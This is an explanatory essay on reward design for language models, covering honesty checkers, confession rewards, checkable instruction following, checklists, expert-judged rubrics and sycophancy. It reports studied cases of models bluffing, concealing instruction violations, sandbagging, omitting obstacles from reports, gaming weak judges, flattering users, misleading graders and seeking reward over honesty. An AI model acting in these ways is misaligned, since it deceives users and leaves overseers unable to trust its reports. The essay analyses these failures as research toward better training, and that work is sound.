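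| Abstention in mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse. The rule is less reliable just below 1, where some runs survived. The ranges for code are also wide, so those results fit the rule but are only a loose test of it.

A pr/b of 0.78 corresponds to a penalty of about 9 for a wrong answer, which means the model should answer only when it is at least 90 percent confident. The model was right about 70 percent of the time overall, so it was presumably at least 90 percent likely to solve many of the easier problems. Ideally, it would have answered those and skipped the rest, but it almost stopped answering altogether. A penalty of about 3 didn't cause this, at least in the single run that tested it.

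### Why some runs below the threshold recover

The success rate p changes during training. A checker rewards only counterexamples that work, so the policy's attempts improve. Honesty recovers if pr rises above b while honest attempts are still common, but not if those attempts disappear first.

To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control that rewarded honest attempts at random. Each attempt earned r with probability equal to the starting model's p, whether or not it was valid. The average reward was initially the same as with a real checker, but better attempts did not earn more. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with a real checker survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. All nine runs with random rewards collapsed.

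On the two-step logic task at pr/b = 0.95, honesty fell as low as 6 percent in the runs with a checker, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent. The success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, raising pr/b to about 1.07. For three runs on the harder task at pr/b = 0.92, the researchers used a model of this process, fitted to other runs, to estimate each run's chance of recovering at 4 to 13 percent. They recorded that prediction before the runs finished, and none recovered fully.

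These results support using a checker even where its initial incentives are slightly wrong, but the margin is narrow. On the two-step task, a run's outcome depended on chance only between about 0.92 and 0.95, and at 0.80 every run collapsed.

### Why honesty can fall first

Runs just above the threshold often became less honest before they recovered. The reason is that "correct" is a bluff on a buggy program but the right answer on a correct one. When training reinforces it on correct programs, some of the effect spills over to buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov include this in a fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty:

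p̃ × r / b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate with more weight on the programs where the policy still gives both answers, and κ is the pull from the correct programs. For code,

κ = s × W_correct / W_buggy

Each W is the sum of h(1 − h) over one kind of program, where h is the probability that the policy answers "buggy". For a single program, h(1 − h) is 0.25 when the policy is evenly split and about 0.01 when it gives one answer with 99 percent probability. The factor s measures how strongly an update on one kind of program changes answers on the other. As the policy answers "correct" more consistently for the correct programs, W_correct shrinks, κ falls, and the result depends increasingly on the simple comparison of pr with b.

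On the logic task, honesty fell from 99 percent to between 84 and 94 percent at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, then recovered to at least 94 percent. On code, it fell almost to zero at a ratio of 1.25 and was still recovering when training stopped. A developer who watched only the first steps of such a run might wrongly conclude that the reward had failed.

Training on buggy programs alone removed the dip. After ten steps the coding model recognised 92 percent of the bugs, compared with 26 percent when the training included correct programs. But by step 30 it labelled every correct program buggy too.

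### The danger of paying too much for honesty

If the reward for answering "buggy" is too high, the spillover also works in the other direction, and training on buggy programs starts to change the answers on correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements taken before training that this would happen on code when pr/b passed about 2.2.

After training at a ratio of 2, the two coding models called 79 and 78 percent of correct programs correct, compared with 80 and 74 percent before training. At a ratio of 3, the figures were 45 and 52 percent, so both models called about half of the correct programs buggy. They also recognised 93 and 87 percent of the bugs. Calling a correct program buggy is no more truthful than calling a buggy one correct, so checking only the buggy programs would overstate the models' honesty.

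A developer can start with a large reward and reduce it once the success rate has risen enough, instead of keeping it high throughout. On the three-step logic task, extra training that rewarded only valid proofs raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. With r then set to 1.39 times b, the ratio was 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the improved one. In three runs each, the improved model stayed at least 67 percent honest and ended at 78 to 82 percent, while the original fell to between 4 and 15 percent honest before ending at 20 to 47 percent.

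The check also matters during the generous phase. On the two-step task, a model trained with generous rewards from a checker stayed at least 89 percent honest after the cut. A model trained with generous but random rewards had not improved its success rate, and its honesty dropped to 29 percent before recovering.

### Is a collapsed model lying?

A model that calls every program correct might recognise the bugs and misreport them, or it might have lost the ability to recognise them. Only the first would be dishonest. To tell the two apart on the two-step logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Before reinforcement learning began, they trained the probe to separate derivable conclusions from underivable ones. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models.

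Given one problem of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly 92 to 99 percent of the time. The models therefore still contained the information, although their answers no longer reflected it. But the probe's scores had shifted, so with its original cutoff it labelled 55 to 98 percent of the underivable conclusions as derivable, just as the models did. Without correct answers to recalibrate the probe, someone relying on it would have missed many of the bluffs.

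All these models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps on narrow tasks. Every code run used a single random seed, and the probe covers only one logic task. The arithmetic behind the threshold doesn't depend on a model's size, but the dip, the ceiling and the chance of recovery depend on how updates spread between tasks, which could differ in a larger model. Open-ended advice poses a more basic problem, because there may be no counterexample to reward, and so no p to measure.

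### Rewarding a confession separately

Penalties for dishonesty can teach a model to hide it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid this by rewarding admissions separately. After the model answers, the developers ask it for a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything uncertain. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

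OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. OpenAI's wording implies that this is a share of all cases, so the model must have concealed a larger share of its violations. If it had broken its instructions in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have concealed 22 percent of those violations.

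The confession grader is a language model with no answer key, and a policy could learn to fool it too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a policy has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 percent chance of fooling the tests. Cheating then earns more reward on average. If the confession grader would accept a false confession half the time and an honest one more often, honesty earns more reward in the confession. This resembles Bottman and Oblomkov's comparison, but an admission that the model can support with evidence takes the place of the counterexample.

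OpenAI tested the idea with a deliberately weak judge for both rewards. In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the policy learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its real length. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting violations in the answers, but the policy admitted more of them in its confessions, eventually almost all.

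This is encouraging, but a wrong word count is easy to verify once someone points it out. Barak and colleagues concede that confessions may not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. In a later training run, confessions improved on most tests but seemed to get worse on one for *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. In most of those failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. That motive is harder to check from the text than the wrong answers are.

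According to OpenAI, most other failures came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Such a confession is honest but untrue, since a model that sincerely believed that water flushes out warfarin would have nothing to confess. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to detect misbehaviour, not prevent it, and describes the experiments as a small-scale proof of concept.

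Models in use still leave out things their users need to know. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

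A reward for work that looks finished could produce this behaviour, since mentioning a missing file might lower a response's score. But comparing released models doesn't show what caused the change, because they can differ in many parts of their training. Testing this explanation would require training two copies of the same model and changing only whether the grader gives credit for reporting an obstacle.

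## Can helpfulness be made into a checkable reward?

A helpful reply does what the user asked and does it well. A program can sometimes check whether the reply does what was asked, but a reader has to judge how well it does it.

### Instructions that a program can check

The Tülu 3 team had already trained on constraints such as word counts. Developers usually measure how well models follow such constraints with IFEval, a test with 25 types of constraint, such as a required keyword or a maximum number of sentences. By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80 percent on it. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned these 25 types rather than how to follow constraints in general. They wrote 58 new types for a test called IFBench, including one that requires two statements for every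 question. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, scored below 50 percent on it.

The researchers then wrote another 29 types of constraint for training, none of which appear in IFBench. They attached several constraints at a time to ordinary requests and trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with GRPO. The reward was a weighted sum over the constraints the response met.

| Test | Before | After |
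|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraint types used in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (new constraint types) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The skill carries over to unseen constraints, though fewer than half of the IFBench responses passed even after training. The gains also varied by type of constraint, with IFBench scores rising from 7.0 to 48.1 percent on constraints about individual words but only from 45.3 to 53.1 percent on those about counting.

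Variety in the training data helped. Training with up to five or six constraints per request gave better results than training with fewer, although the test prompts never contain more than three. The model did worse when the numerical limits in training never overlapped with those in the test (20 to 40 sentences in one, 1 to 20 in the other). A wider range that included the test values worked at least as well as the exact test range. *VerIF* (2025), a similar project, trained on five broad kinds of constraint and also reports improvement on most of the other kinds in IFEval.

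### What happens to the rest of the answer

The 12-point fall on AlpacaEval 2 shows that training on checkable constraints can make responses worse. One of Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts gives a word problem about pricing potted flowers and requires the response to include at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, five uses of the word "interview" and four unrelated keywords. The trained model's published response repeats the required words in bold at length. The reward doesn't penalize this because the program checks only the constraints.

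Pyatkin and colleagues also showed GPT-4.1 each prompt without its constraints and had it rate how well the responses answered it. The original model got higher ratings than the trained one. That comparison is a little unfair to the trained model, because it obeys more of the constraints, and a summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet will read oddly to a judge that hasn't been shown the rule. The AlpacaEval result is better evidence of harm, because most of its prompts are ordinary requests.

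As a remedy, they added a reward model that scores the whole response. If V is the reward for meeting the constraints and S is the reward model's score, the total is

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7

F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V if V ≤ 0

where 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. With a single constraint worth 1 point, a good answer that meets it earns 2 and a poor answer that meets it earns 0.5. A good answer that misses it earns 0, so a pile of keywords still beats a useful reply with one word too many.

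This reward brought AlpacaEval 2 back up to 31.6, but IFBench reached only 30, a gain of 4.5 points over the starting model instead of 19.1. The figures come from step 1,100, and the two runs may not have had equal training. Even so, the reward seems to have removed most of the gain in instruction following along with the damage.

*VerIF* uses code to check the constraints it can and a language model to judge the rest. Leaving out the code lowered the IFEval score from 84.5 to 76.2 percent, but not the score on CFBench, a broader test of constraints, which was 73 percent without the code and 72 percent with it. The code therefore helped only on IFEval, where constraints are easy to count. Leaving out the judge lowered the CFBench score to 59 percent.

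### Turning a request into a checklist

Many requests contain requirements that a program can't check by counting. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) turns each request into a list of yes-or-no questions. For a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the questions are whether the text is in Spanish and whether it is an accurate and complete translation. A checklist is a kind of rubric, but its criteria come from the request rather than from an expert's answer.

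In one study, researchers built checklists for 130,000 requests from real conversations with chatbots. Four small models each answered the request, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then used their answers to list the ways an answer could fail, giving each item a weight from 0 to 100. These lists worked better in training than lists the model wrote from the request alone, perhaps because a bad answer draws attention to requirements that are easy to overlook.

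The same 72-billion-parameter model scored each response from 0 to 100 on each checklist item. It did this 25 times per item, and the average was the judge's score. If a short program could check the item, its result of 0 or 100 was averaged with the judge's score. In the Spanish example, a program gave 100 to a jumble of several languages, but the judge with the checklist gave it 0. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 to both the jumble and the correct translation.

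The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than GRPO. Before training, they sampled two responses to each request and kept the 40 percent of pairs that differed most on any one checklist item. DPO then made the better response in each pair more likely. The model generated no new responses during training, so it had much less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The results are therefore a fair test of whether checklists pick good responses, but they provide only weak evidence about whether checklists resist exploitation.

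| What ranked the pairs | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Judge's overall score | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork, a leading reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench use instructions with constraints, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use general requests. The IFEval column shows the strictest version of the score, and the AlpacaEval column shows the length-corrected score.

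The same model produced both the judge's overall score and the checklist score, so the difference between those rows comes from splitting the judgment into items and adding programs. These changes added 8 points on InFoBench and 5 on FollowBench. Viswanathan and colleagues stress that only the checklist improved results on every benchmark, though the improvement on this version of IFEval is 0.1 points. The reward model did better on general requests, by a clear margin on AlpacaEval. Checklists seem to teach a model to do what the request specifies, while a reward model also picks up qualities people like but don't think to ask for.

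When a request is dangerous, a checklist drawn from it will reward answers that carry it out well. That may explain why checklist scores ranked the better response higher in 71.4 percent of safety comparisons on RewardBench, a test for reward models, compared with 93.0 percent for the Skywork reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues say that their method is no substitute for safety training.

In early experiments, the model sometimes exploited the grader even with fixed pairs, by writing a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer. An overview of a cover letter, for example, can mention everything the letter should contain. The researchers therefore added an item with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a suitable tone. The specific items were not enough without this general judgment, which is no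 easier to verify than helpfulness itself.

### Experts compare plans before and after training

Programs or language models produced all five of those benchmark scores. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used human experts as judges instead. The model's task was to write a research plan for a given goal, such as finding a way to automatically improve the documentation that language models rely on when they use software tools. Carrying out every plan to test it would take far too long for training.

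A published paper contains a goal, the constraints its researchers faced and a solution that worked. Goel and colleagues had a language model extract a goal, a reference plan and a ten-item rubric from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B to write plans, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. Only the judge saw the rubric, which made grading a plan easier than writing one.

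A rubric item counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also satisfied seven general guidelines on matters such as specific detail, justified reasoning and reasonable cost. Some of these guidelines were adapted from HealthBench and similar benchmarks. After a smaller policy was trained with both the rubrics and the guidelines, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that its plans met 29.7 percent of items. When either was left out of training, the figure was about 20 percent.

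Plans grew much longer in Goel and colleagues' early experiments, so they subtracted a full point from the reward of any plan over 750 words, enough to cancel a perfect rubric score. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policies had no such limit, and their longer answers contained more false claims.

Twenty-five experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, then compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, and each had 45 minutes per comparison, for a total of 225 hours.

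| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Sounder investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

This is some of the best evidence that rubric training can improve open-ended work, because the judges were people with relevant expertise who took their time. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. All three experts agreed on only a third of the goals, where they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the original model's twice. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only predict which would produce better results.

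The experts' complaints match what happened in training. The frozen judge's scores for cost and effort kept improving, while scores from Claude Sonnet 4, which wasn't used in the reward, got worse. The policy had learned to write plans that looked thorough to its judge, and it packed in more steps despite the word limit. After about step 120, the two judges' overall scores also began to diverge. Goel and colleagues noticed this and used the model from step 100, so the experts never saw the later plans, which contained more superfluous detail.

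Their result depended on a stronger model to decide when to stop. They point out that a developer training a leading model would have no stronger judge and would need human experts at this stage too.

### When judges prefer the machine's version

An expert can usually name what a research plan needs. It is harder to say what makes writing good, and language models may judge it differently from expert writers. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested for such a difference at Meta in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They took high-quality academic papers, removed one section from each, such as the introduction or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of similar length. A judge then compared the replacement with the original. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges, and each judge saw every pair in both orders.

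The judges preferred the machine-written section to the expert's in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the sections were scored with a rubric for each paper, generated by a procedure GPT-5.6 designed, the model's section scored higher than the expert's every time. A policy trained on either the judges' preferences or the rubric scores would learn to write more like the model and less like the expert.

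Other researchers have seen the same bias. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish* (2025) reports that language models preferred their own writing to that of Nobel Prize winners.

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose uses existing expert writing as a kind of answer key for the judge. It has three steps:

1. Collect passages by experts and have the current model write competing versions. Then repeatedly revise the instructions for generating rubrics, so that the resulting rubrics score the experts' versions as far above the model's as possible.
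2. Train the model with reinforcement learning against those rubrics.
3. Return to the first step with the improved model, and stop when no rubric can be found that separates it from the experts.

On papers held back for testing, the judge scored the human-written sections higher when it used the revised rubrics, reversing the original result. This shows that the judge could detect differences that favoured the experts once the rubric included them.

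The method assumes that the expert's version is better and that the rubric captures why, but either assumption may be wrong. If experts cite their own earlier work more often than the model does, a criterion that rewards self-citation would widen the gap between their scores without measuring quality. Readers also don't always prefer the expert's version. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a preregistered study in which readers preferred such outputs to the work of expert human writers. The stopping rule is also ambiguous, since the gap may close because the model writes as well as the experts or because the rubric generator can't find the differences that remain.

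The human test of the trained model consisted of only 38 blind judgments, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report on Meta's first announcement of the work. Researchers who compared sections written for their own papers chose the trained Qwen3.5-27B over the untrained version 16 times to 2, and readers of short stories chose it 19 times to 1. Results that lopsided are unlikely to be luck, but the test didn't compare the model with the experts. The method helped much less with encyclopedia articles. On a learned rubric where human writing scored 10, training raised the model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9.

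### Using the user's approval as the reward

Developers can avoid defining helpfulness by asking users whether they liked a response, as ChatGPT does with its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or their interests is called *sycophancy*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

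OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

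A reward signal can lose influence if its weight falls, even when its scores stay the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI hasn't published its scores or weights. If the primary signal has 90 percent of the weight, the honest reply gets a total of 0.77 and the flattering one 0.63. If its share falls to 60 percent, the flattering reply leads by 0.72 to 0.68, and training favours flattery.

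OpenAI's checks before release missed the update's sycophancy. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the test and trial results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

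In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Such feedback arrives before anyone knows whether the advice was good.

The episode is strong evidence that user approval is a risky proxy for helpfulness, but only indirect evidence about language-model judges. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from people, who had no answer key or rubric. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and described no training run that removed only the new signal, so we don't know how much that signal contributed.

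### A reward for style that spread

A year later, OpenAI described a sillier failure in more detail. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. OpenAI trained this style with a reward that scored how well responses fitted it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175 percent after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and rose further with GPT-5.4.

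The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". It used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared training responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to responses with these words.

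Goblin metaphors are one way to sound playful, so rewarding playfulness made them more common, whether or not they improved the answer. This bias resembled the ones that Wang and colleagues planted in their judge, but it arose by accident.

The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, even though OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when those instructions were present. As mentions of the creatures rose in responses with the instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without them. Reusing the model's output as training data probably made this worse. Developers often train models to imitate selected responses from earlier reinforcement learning, and OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data it used this way for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

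For anyone using a judge as a grader, the spread is more worrying than the goblins themselves, because it means that an error in a reward for one narrow purpose can change a model's behaviour everywhere, including where developers aren't looking for it. One case isn't enough to tell how often this happens. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the Nerdy reward came from a trained reward model or a language model with written criteria, so it's also unclear which is more prone to such errors. Either way, the reward was a learned judgment of style, with no correct answer to check it against.

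The goblins were also unusually easy to trace, because a program can count how often a word appears. Even so, employees and users noticed the habit before any test detected it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress such mentions. OpenAI also searched the data and found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

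## Which properties resist checking, and why?

Many of the qualities developers want in a response are harder to check for than the presence of a particular word. A grader usually sees the prompt and the text of one response, sometimes with a rubric or a reference answer. It can check a quality reliably only if that material is enough to determine whether the response has it.

A grader that sees only the text must give the same score to two identical correct answers, even if one model knew the answer and the other guessed. Its J as a test of honesty is therefore zero for this pair, however capable it is. In practice, a guess often reads a little differently from knowledge, and a good grader can use such clues. But training then rewards guesses that read like knowledge, so the clues tend to disappear.

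The information needed to check a property can be missing for five reasons. The property may depend on facts about the speaker, on what happens once somebody uses the response, on effects that appear late, on a standard that informed people dispute, or on something the designers meant but did not write down. Belief and motive are both facts about the speaker, but they have separate rows here because they need different evidence.

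| Property | What a grader would need to know | Usual proxy | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | What the model takes to be true | Agreement with an answer key | Rewards lucky guesses and penalises sincere mistakes |
| Good motive | How the model would act if it expected a different reward | Good behaviour in the response | Rewards a model that behaves well only when it pays |
| Safety in use | Who is asking and what they will do | A label on the prompt, or a judge's forecast | Refuses the worried relative or helps the poisoner |
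| Lasting benefit | How the user is doing months later | The user's immediate approval | Rewards flattery |
| Quality by a disputed standard | Whose standard to apply | One judge's verdict, or a majority's | Turns one view into the only answer |
| Doing what was meant | The purpose behind the instructions | Tests, a rubric or a formal statement | Rewards meeting the letter of the task |

### What the model believes

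*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem of belief with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and people choose actions by looking at the predicted footage. A thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The footage would look fine, but the AI may well represent the theft internally, since that would help it predict what the camera shows.

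To find out whether the diamond is still there, people could train a *reporter*, a component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions about the vault, and grade it on cases where they know the truth. Full marks could go to a reporter that says what the AI's internal state indicates, but also to one that predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude. The two agree on every training case, because people can only label the cases they understand, but they disagree about the photograph, which is the case that matters. Christiano and colleagues examined a series of training strategies and described how each could still produce the wrong reporter.

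A medical grader has the same weakness. If physicians can only mark down the errors they notice, a policy that gives answers physicians would accept earns the same reward as one that gives true answers until a physician accepts a false answer, and then it earns more.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect with human graders in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. People approved of more answers after the models were trained, but the answers were no more likely to be right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 on the programs. Although nobody had trained them to mislead, the models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write faulty programs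 that passed the tests people tried.

This is an old result with small models and hurried evaluators, who would have caught some of the errors with more time. It is still useful because the tasks had answer keys, so the researchers could count the errors the evaluators missed. Open-ended advice has no answer key, so a developer training on it would have seen only that approval was rising.

Researchers can't tell from the text what a model believes, so they have tried looking inside the model. Bottman and Oblomkov's probe did this for a logic task, but it needed correct answers to set its cutoff. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that, as of December, Anthropic's team had found it difficult to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms and now favours safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team is having more success translating internal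 activity into text, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A model's internals are still the most promising evidence of what it believes, because they can differ between two models that write the same sentence. But if a monitor of those internals were used as the grader, training would favour any change to them that improved the score. A model that hid its uncertainty from the monitor would score as well as one that was honest about it.

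### Whether it behaves well for the right reason

A model's motive can be hard to check because a developer may find nothing wrong with any single response. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one do the same things and earn the same reward.

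The difference shows only when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example from late in the training of OpenAI's o3. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model replied "4".

Such examples are suggestive, but a capable model may suspect a test and behave accordingly. The team, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of the model learned that OpenAI's grader rewards some behaviour while the company's leadership wants the opposite. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the gap between them:

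gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it and leadership opposes it) − (rate when the two are swapped)

The documents have to mention both the grader and the users, because a model that learned only that the grader likes a certain style might infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them.

Højmark and colleagues started with trivial questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They tested four versions of o3 without safety training, taken from different stages of one training run, on 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap in the grader's favour grew over the run, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later versions were probably not just better at absorbing the documents.

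They then moved on to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it can't finish its programming task without that tool. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
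| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 percent is close to the late version's rate before it saw any of the documents. The 9 percent is more interesting, because the model kept its word once it believed that doing so would benefit it. A grader would have had good reason to give those responses full marks for honesty. The gap was also much larger for the late version in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

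The method seems to measure roughly what it should. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately trained two models that learned to cheat on coding tests. On one question of style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the cheating version, but only from 2 to 15 for the other model, Kimi K2.5. The method did worse with a model that the researchers had trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

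The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result might reflect badly designed documents, so this one doesn't refute their finding, but it leaves open whether o3 is typical.

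A model's internal activity also provides some evidence about its motives. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though the model never mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. The representation therefore caused some of the model's behaviour, but a model can be aware of a grader without caring about its verdict.

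### How a trait spreads without being rewarded

A developer doesn't have to reward attention to graders for it to become common, because training also reinforces whatever else successful responses contain. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that biologists use for natural selection. For a trait that a reader could find in the text itself,

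change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s is the amount of the trait in a response, ω is the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before, and Cov is their covariance. Suppose that 40 percent of responses agree with a hint from the user. If an update multiplies the probability of those responses by 1.15 on average, it must multiply the probability of the others by 0.9 on average to keep the total at 100 percent. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.15 − 0.4 × 1, or 0.06, so agreement rises from 40 to 46 percent, which can happen even if the reward does not measure agreement.

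Soubki and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, with multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was right 10 to 90 percent of the time depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. To measure sycophancy, they changed a wrong suggestion to a different wrong suggestion and recorded how far the model's answers followed. The equation closely accounted for the change in this measure during training. However, calculating ω requires the model from after the update, so the equation explains where a change came from but can't forecast it from the reward alone.

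In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues measure which parts of training make a trait more or less common. They predict that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

Simple arithmetic shows why this might be so. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, divided equally among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced in 100 steps, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000. With 500 kinds of task, each trick gets only two steps, but the habit still gets 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy mathematical model, similarly concludes that enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if it is very rare at first.

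By the same logic, training would strengthen a habit of doing what users mean if graders rewarded it everywhere. But real graders have gaps, and a policy that tracks what the grader rewards can earn reward there too.

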